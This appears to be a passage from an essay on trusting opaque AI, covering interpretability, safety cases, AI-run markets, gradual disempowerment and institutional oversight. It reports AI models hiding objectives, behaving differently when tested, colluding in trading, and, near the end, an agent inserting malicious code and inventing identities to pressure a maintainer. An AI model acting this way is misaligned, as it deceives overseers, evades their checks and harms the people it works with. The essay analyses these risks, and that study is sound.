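The same disagreement came up again on a forum in 2026. One writer had imagined a serious alignment plan in which engineers would understand how every part of a mind works and could write code to do the same job. A critic replied that no such tidy code exists. He compared a network to Microsoft's Windows and Office, which he put at about 400 million lines of code. He thought they are that long because they must handle almost anything a user might do, and that a network that imitates human writing must handle even more. He expected that people could guarantee only roughly where such a system will end up.

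One reply was that this was no comfort, because people could then never know enough to hand control safely to something more intelligent than themselves. Another was that a programmer can change one piece of Word without knowing the rest, because Word is built largely from simple, reusable parts, and that nobody can do this with a large language model. The critic may well be right about what researchers will find inside networks. But the difficulty of understanding a system doesn't reduce the evidence needed to rely on it. The farmer's rule depends on L and B, and neither includes the difficulty of learning metallurgy.

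Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more practical case for looking inside AI models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for models, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most of their problems by 2027. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. This is good evidence for giving investigators access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

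Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued a few weeks after Amodei that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI. Current methods capture only part of what a network does, and researchers can't easily tell what they have missed. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism therefore would not show that the model has none, although finding one would be strong evidence of deception. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, so he recommends using several imperfect methods together.

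Combining tests with interpretability helps less when both tend to miss the same deceptive models. If tests miss one deceptive model in five and interpretability misses half, the two together miss one in ten, as long as their failures are independent. They could still miss one in five if the deceptive models that pass the tests are also the hardest to interpret.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, since Nanda also wants the research to continue. Researchers can already explain some small skills in detail, though these explanations fall far short of showing why an agent oversteps its instructions. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. They found where the model represents the number of characters in the current line and how it compares that number with the width.

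Interpretability may be more useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a model's awareness of being tested affects the result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal patterns linked to recognising an artificial situation and suppressed them during tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is a little like disconnecting the part of a Volkswagen that detects an emissions test. The method doesn't require understanding the whole model, but researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found.

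### Making the case before training

If no single method is good enough, a developer has to show how several are good enough together. This is the purpose of a safety case, which engineers have long used in aviation and other dangerous industries. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that a safety case for AI should ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it thought a mathematical guarantee was probably unachievable.

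*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that a system is safe. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, which may be enough for a program that only drafts letters. For an agent on a network, the developer might argue instead that outside controls would stop it. If the system is capable enough to defeat those controls, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence for this argument more than for the others.

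OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

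The guidelines are also meant to give somebody a reason to find mistakes. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. These rules would have been useful at Moody's, where people who doubted the ratings had little power to stop them. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, and the guidelines don't cover how the model is used after training.

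Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning about it. The claim about detection supports two of the others. Tests are more convincing if researchers can read the model's reasoning to see whether it knew it was being tested, and a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if monitors could have missed an attempt. Losing the ability to monitor the model's reasoning would therefore weaken three of the four claims.

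Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineers' methods will carry over to very capable AI. A safety engineer first decides what belongs to the system and what to its surroundings, then specifies the conditions in which the system has to be safe. Long argues that anyone who tries this with advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about agents. An agent on a network can write a program that keeps running after the agent has finished, and somebody has to decide whether that program is part of the system. Nobody can list the conditions the agent will meet either, as EASA asks applicants to do for aircraft.

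This objection is strong against an agent with free internet access and much weaker against one that can only propose changes to a website. A developer can narrow the job until the case becomes manageable. Rohin Shah wanted to take the same approach to a sorting network whose answers all had to be right. Narrowing helps least with safety research, because the research results are supposed to apply to systems that don't exist yet.

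Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine its four claims. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but complained that they will have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

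Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect what readers can conclude. Readers therefore have better protection than buyers of mortgage bonds had, although OpenAI still chose who would judge it, as the banks that issued those bonds did.

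## Markets and institutions in which AI agents do the work

An office worker can read the letters her AI agent writes before they go out. But when agents also set prices, approve loans and place orders for thousands of firms, everyone depends on the combined result of decisions that nobody reviews. People have depended on markets in this way for centuries. A farmer can buy a plough without knowing how the price of iron was set. Some writers conclude that people can learn to rely on AI as they rely on markets, while others think markets have been trustworthy partly because people did the work in them.

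### Prices, forms and pixels

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) makes the most detailed comparison of the three. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, treats them all as inventions for handling more information than one mind can. A market reduces a harvest to a price, a benefits office reduces a person to ticked boxes on a form, and an image classifier reduces a face to pixels. Each finds patterns in these narrow inputs, but not what causes them. As a result, all three are fast and consistent but miss whatever the inputs leave out.

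Danzig points out that people already tolerate a lot of opacity in markets. Newspapers print conflicting explanations of the previous day's share prices, and if anyone could predict prices reliably, nobody would need the market to find them. He thinks the acceptable amount of opacity depends on a person's role. A driver only needs to know the controls. A loan applicant mostly wants the system to take account of her circumstances. An officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a computer has labelled hostile needs to know when the computer tends to be wrong. Overseers need to understand the most, because their job is to find failures nobody else has noticed.

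Danzig's main practical lesson is that overseers should treat intelligent machines more like junior officials than like equipment. An army tests a truck before buying it and afterwards checks mainly for wear. New officials pass an examination, serve probation and get wider powers only as their supervisors see how they use the ones they have. Danzig thinks AI needs the same continuous reassessment, because it changes and meets situations that its tests didn't cover.

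This advice holds up better today than his claim that only humans have insight into causes, which is hard to maintain now that agents find and repair faults in software they have never seen before. But probation works less well for a model than for a clerk. A clerk's mistakes mostly stay in one office, while a firm that promotes a model promotes every copy at once, so the same mistake can recur wherever the model is used. The firm may also replace the model within months with one that has no service record. And some models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas few clerks behave well throughout their probation only because they know they are on it.

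A post on the forum LessWrong, *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, takes the comparison further:

1. People fear that AI could destroy humanity because it may be superintelligent, improve itself exponentially, be hard to align and be a black box.
2. Markets have all four properties. They produce far more than unorganised people could, world output grows exponentially, monopolies and other market failures are common, and nobody knows who made a given pencil.
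3. Humanity has survived centuries of markets.
4. So those four properties are not enough to make something a threat to humanity's existence.

The argument works only if "superintelligent" means the same thing for markets and for AI. The post calls a market superintelligent because it produces more than unorganised people do, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can outthink people at almost everything. One commenter illustrated the difference with fifteen housecats that trade treats through chutes in the walls. By his figures, fifteen cats have as many connections between brain cells as one person, but they could never learn abstract mathematics by trading, because each trade conveys so little information. A market of people is limited in the same way, but a single AI system might not be.

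Step 3 relies on a centuries-long track record, but for nearly all of that time people did the buying, selling and managing.

Dean Ball's essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* gives a reason to expect that AI will stay opaque. Ball calls neural networks emergent orders, Hayek's idea of organised systems that nobody designed, because developers set up the training but don't decide what each part of the network will do. He also draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that even with complete information, some systems can't be predicted any faster than by running them. If neural networks are like this, a law requiring a full explanation of them would rule out the most capable ones. Ball still expects engineers to make them fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable.

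Ball also describes emergent orders as self-adaptive. A reader objected that this fits the training of a network but not clearly the trained network. Ball replied that a trained network is a kind of frozen order, which can still be hard to understand. This is true, but the reader's point matters for anyone who wants to rely on networks as people rely on markets. When a dealer's ploughs break, buyers go elsewhere without needing to know why, but a trained network keeps its faults until somebody retrains or replaces it.

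People can also sometimes predict and limit the overall behavior of an irreducible system. An engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler and fit a safety valve without being able to predict the path of every molecule. Regulators could similarly ask for limits on what a network does without asking for an account of every step. Another reader complained that the essay gave no reason to think emergent orders are safe, and Ball answered that his subject was interpretability. His essay is a good argument against demanding complete explanations, but it doesn't provide the evidence that would have to replace them.

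### Doing as one is told

Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people constantly follow advice they can't assess, and gain by it. This is a reply to the worry that someone who does so gives up control over her own life, even if the advice is good. A child who stays away from the stove because her parents said so avoids burns just as well as one who understands heat. Ferreira calls the first child a mere conformer and the second a knowing conformer.

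A bank manager merely conforms when he approves loans according to an algorithm's risk categories. If the algorithm sorts applicants well enough, the bank makes money and sound businesses get loans, even though nobody can say why an applicant was put in a particular category. Ferreira calls such arrangements divisions of deliberative labour. Courts use them when they accept another court's finding without re-examining it. People would accomplish far less if they insisted on understanding everything they took part in, so Ferreira concludes that mere conformity usually supports people's agency.

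Ferreira admits that a mere conformer is bad at extrapolating. The manager may notice that the algorithm considers customer reviews, but he doesn't know how much weight it gives them, so he can't use this to judge an applicant himself. If he wrongly thinks reviews decide everything, he will do worse than if he had noticed nothing.

A larger gap in the argument is that Ferreira assumes from the start that the process works. A bad process can cause much larger losses than having none, though Ferreira thinks there is no general reason to consider it worse, since people fail to reach their goal either way. A bank with no way to judge small businesses lends them nothing and forgoes some profit, while a bank with a faulty algorithm can lend them its entire capital. Obedience is usually safe for the child because her parents care about her and will notice if their rules hurt her. An adult who follows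 a machine needs a similar reason to think that it serves her goals and that somebody will notice if it stops doing so.

### When the traders are machines

Programs already do much of the trading in financial markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier describes how reliance on these programs could fail. He calls the scenario speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its dangers.

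He starts with a definition. A person understands something, relative to a question, if a deeper correct account would not noticeably change the answer. Let a(M, i) be the answer that her present account M gives in circumstances i, and a(M′, i) the answer from a more detailed correct account M′. She understands if

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

for every such M′ and all the circumstances the question covers, where ε is the error she can tolerate. By this standard, Brunnermeier says, society understood aspirin long before 1971, because the discovery of its mechanism didn't change how doctors prescribed it. That is right for headaches. For children with flu it was wrong for eighty years, and nobody knew. The definition allows for this, since a better account can show that people had misunderstood something but no amount of success can prove that they hadn't.

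For Brunnermeier, collective understanding also requires institutions, such as courts and regulators, that let people evaluate one another's work, detect failures and impose consequences.

AI agents could upset this through what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, but not vice versa. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including everything central bankers have published, but people have no comparable way to learn how a model decides. Opacity alone doesn't create the asymmetry, because an erratic, incomprehensible program has no advantage over anyone.

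His example is a 2016 game of Go in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake and only later saw how strong it was. Once they understood why it was strong, the asymmetry was gone, at least for that move.

In a market, the asymmetry would make prices harder to interpret. Suppose everyone knows that informed traders push up the price of tin by £1 for every 1,000 tonnes of expected shortage. If the price rises by £3, anybody can infer that these traders expect a shortage of 3,000 tonnes. Now suppose AI agents do most of the trading, and people know only that the agents push up the price by between 50p and £3 per 1,000 tonnes. The same £3 rise could then mean an expected shortage of anything from 1,000 to 6,000 tonnes, so people couldn't tell how large a shortage the agents expect, even though the price reflects it.

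Brunnermeier expects this to make markets less stable. Human traders normally buy when a price falls too far, but they will hold back if they can't tell whether it has. Some will leave the market. Trading programs may also learn to collude without communicating, so investigators would find no messages to prove it. He cites a 2025 study in which programs that learn by trial and error coordinated more than language models did.

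Hayek's tin user, however, can respond to a higher price without knowing why it rose, whether people or machines set it. So prices that are hard to interpret are mainly a problem for people who use them as information, such as investors and central bankers. The tin user has a problem only if the price stops following scarcity, for instance because the programs collude. Danzig's newspapers also show that people were never very good at explaining price movements, so the loss may be smaller than Brunnermeier's comparison with a shared understanding suggests.

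His argument is stronger for central banks, which must both interpret market prices and make their own plans clear to traders. A central bank sets short-term interest rates and explains how it would respond to changes in the economy. Traders use this information to set long-term rates, which affect mortgages and business investment. The bank then looks at those rates to learn what traders know about the economy. This is already difficult because the rates also reflect traders' guesses about what the bank will do. A bank that didn't understand how AI traders made those guesses couldn't separate them from what the traders knew about the economy.

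Traders who understand the central bank can also deter it from raising interest rates when the economy needs it to. If enough funds borrow heavily to buy bonds, a rise could bankrupt them all and cause a financial crisis. Human traders can do this too, but Brunnermeier fears that AI agents could do it through moves whose purpose the bank would recognise only afterwards, like AlphaGo's moves in Go. He gives no example of this happening, so for now it is only a possibility to prepare for.

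### A trading floor for people

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to split markets into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast orders, mostly from AI. If the fast venue malfunctioned, regulators could switch it off and move essential trading to the slow one, where people would have kept their skills. He compares the split to a ship's watertight compartments and accepts that it would make trading less efficient in normal times.

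Human and AI trading venues would be hard to keep separate. If the same share trades in both, traders can profit by buying it where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. This keeps the two prices together, so a crash in one venue would soon reach the other. Regulators could forbid this trade, but then the prices would drift apart and the profit from evading the ban would grow. It would also be hard to keep AI out of the human venue, since a person can enter whatever order her AI recommends. She might then lose the skill to trade without it, as some doctors may lose their own skills by relying on AI.

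The human venue would also lack capacity. If it normally handles 5 per cent of all trading, closing the machine venue would leave it with twenty times its usual volume. Brunnermeier himself says that human traders could not replace the machines. Still, a small human venue would be useful if regulators reserved it for urgent trades, such as a pension fund selling shares to pay its pensioners, and let the rest wait.

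Regulators can also pause trading briefly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. As prices fell, an automatic rule stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds, and its price then steadied. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Officials took nearly five months to publish an explanation, so the pause had helped before anyone understood the crash. Brunnermeier agrees that such pauses have been useful, but expects AI traders to exploit them, for instance by triggering one to shut out rivals.

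Brunnermeier also wants simpler rules, because a detailed rule gives a clever opponent more gaps to find. Before 2008, banks typically needed capital worth 8 per cent of an ordinary business loan but only 1.6 per cent of a AAA mortgage security. With £100 of capital, a bank could hold £1,250 of the loans or £6,250 of the securities, so it had a strong reason to turn loans into AAA securities. Under a flat 5 per cent rule, it could have held £2,000 of either and would have gained nothing by relabelling. But a flat rule encourages banks to choose riskier assets, since safe ones no longer let them hold more. Brunnermeier calls blunt rules a retreat, because they burden good and bad risks alike. They are probably still the better choice when supervisors can't tell safe assets from dangerous ones, because detailed rules depend on that distinction.

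His proposal for rescues is less convincing. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a failing market, to discourage traders from counting on it. Brunnermeier thinks AI will find the pattern behind any vagueness, so only real randomness will work. Suppose a reckless bet gains 10 if a rescue comes and loses 20 if it doesn't. If the bank decides by tossing a fair coin, the bet is worth, on average,

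0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5,

and a sensible trader won't make it. But this only works if the bank really will let the market collapse when the coin comes up tails. Brunnermeier says elsewhere in the paper that promises not to rescue are not credible, and points to what happened in 2008 and after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. A trader, human or AI, would expect the bank to ignore the coin.

Requiring a person to approve large trades has a similar weakness. If she can't understand a trade, she approves it blindly. The requirement then makes somebody liable for the result, as Brunnermeier notes, but doesn't give anyone control over it.

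### What happens when people are no longer needed

All these remedies assume that governments and firms will keep trying to serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) questions this, arguing that markets and states have served people partly because they needed their cooperation. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate if treated badly enough. As AI does more of the work, their refusal matters less.

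Most people could end up with little influence over any of the institutions they live under, even if no AI rebels. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply will lose business to a rival that uses AI. A government whose revenue comes mostly from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each step toward that outcome may look sensible to whoever takes it.

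The long record of rising living standards under ordinary markets comes from economies that needed human labour. It includes no economy that could do without it, much as the record of mortgage bonds before 2006 included no national fall in house prices. This is the most serious problem with citing the success of ordinary markets as a reason to rely on AI-run ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong post made the related argument that AI-run companies would first outcompete poor people, which the rich might not mind, and then the rich, until machines could outbid humans for the farmland that feeds them. Another commenter replied that this argument shows only that this could happen, partly because he expected a superintelligence to appear early in the scenario and change its course.

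A common reply is that people can own AI instead of competing with it, since shareholders receive dividends without working for the company. But most people own few shares, and property rights are worth something only while a state enforces them. Governments in rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, the workers who pay for pensioners expect to be old one day, and people in an automated economy would not have that advantage.

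Others reply that if AI systems faithfully serve their users, everyone could have an adviser that warns them when they are losing influence and helps them organise against it. This would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because an agent that faithfully serves a firm will help it replace its staff if the firm wants that.

States funded by oil offer some evidence, since they need little tax from their citizens. Many political scientists have found that such states tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Norway is a guide, people are more likely to keep their influence when they secure it in law before the money arrives. But even an oil state needs people to work as police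 and civil servants, so it is only a mild version of what Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

### Institutions that vouch for machines

*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) proposes securing trust in automated decisions mainly through institutions rather than through explanations of each decision. A customer who could check everything her mechanic did might as well repair the car herself. Customers rely instead on protections such as reputation, competition and the law.

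Dowding and Taylor want competing algorithms and independent bodies that evaluate them, much as reviewers and certifiers do for other goods. A simple rating may be enough if the evaluator is competent and impartial. They warn that an algorithm often serves its owner as well as its user. An online shop's recommendations, for example, may favor the products with the biggest markup. Evaluators can have a similar conflict of interest, as the rating agencies did before 2008.

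Their proposal deliberately excludes harm to people who had no say in using the algorithm, which includes much of what worries Kulveit and his co-authors. It also assumes that the algorithm can't conceal aims of its own. Within those limits the plan is sensible, but somebody in the institutions still has to understand some things.

When a bank uses an AI agent to approve loans, applicants don't need to know how the agent works, but they do need to know how to appeal and which lenders use a different model. An auditor needs to understand that the bank's records show which borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the bank can't see when it wrongly turned someone down. The auditor can uncover these mistakes by having the bank lend small sums to a few hundred rejected applicants chosen at random. The auditor can do this without understanding the agent,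 as long as the bank can't choose the applicants or dismiss the auditor.

A financial supervisor needs to know how many banks use the same model, because the model's mistakes will hit them all at once. Brunnermeier suggests a stress test in which a widely used model suddenly fails or its maker withdraws it, and banks have to show they can switch to another. To run this test, a supervisor has to understand how banks depend on one another and on their suppliers, but not what the model's weights mean.

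If the auditors and supervisors are AI agents too, they may agree only because they run on the same model. People then have to check at least some of the results against facts that the agents don't control, such as whether a borrower repaid. They also need the power to act on what they find, and *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests they could lose that power.

Some decisions need a person who can judge the work itself. Brunnermeier describes a 2026 evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access, with their makers' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. A maintainer can do this job without knowing how Mythos 5 works, but must be able to read the code and have the authority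 to reject it. If the project had left that decision to another AI agent, the project's safety would have depended on whether that agent gave in to the same pressure.
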